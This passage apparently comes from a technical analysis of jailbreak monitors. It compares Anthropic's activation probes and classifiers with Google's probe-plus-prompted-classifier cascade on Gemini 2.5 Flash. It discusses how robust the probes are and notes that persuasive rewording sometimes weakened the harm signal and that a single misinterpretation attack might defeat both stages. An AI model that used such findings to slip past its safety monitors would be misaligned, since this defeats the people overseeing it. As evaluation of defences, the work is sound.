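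The probe's low correlation with the separate classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a good reason to combine the two, but it doesn't show that the probe is independent of Claude's decisions to refuse. A probe that copied those decisions would also correlate weakly with a separate classifier, and it would miss any harmful request that Claude complied with.

The test on earlier attacks makes it unlikely that the probe merely copies Claude's refusals. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and the classifier failed to flag it, so a probe that reacted only to refusals would have stopped very few. Anthropic's probe stopped almost as many as a separate classifier that had no access to Claude's activations. However, the attackers had not been trying to defeat this probe.

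Anthropic's researchers have taken different positions on how well probes withstand attacks aimed at them. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Anthropic later argued instead that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final answer. Zhao and colleagues' experiments support each view for some attacks, since certain jailbreaks left the harm signal largely intact while persuasive rewording sometimes lowered it.

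The final human test is the most relevant evidence because an attack succeeded only if Claude answered and the monitors failed. The test showed no sign that the probe had made the system easier to break. But it didn't isolate the probe's effect, because the protected model changed from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same time, and the second stage also began to use the probe's score.

The two stages of Google's combination are even less separate, because the probe reads Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and the second stage is a prompted copy of the same model. The combination still made fewer errors than Flash alone, so a probe and a prompted classifier can make different mistakes even when they share all their weights. Google measured this on fixed sets of prompts, though, and an attacker who can make Gemini misinterpret a request might defeat both stages at once. Anthropic's second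 stage at least uses different weights, and it adds little compute because the escalation rate is only 5.5%.
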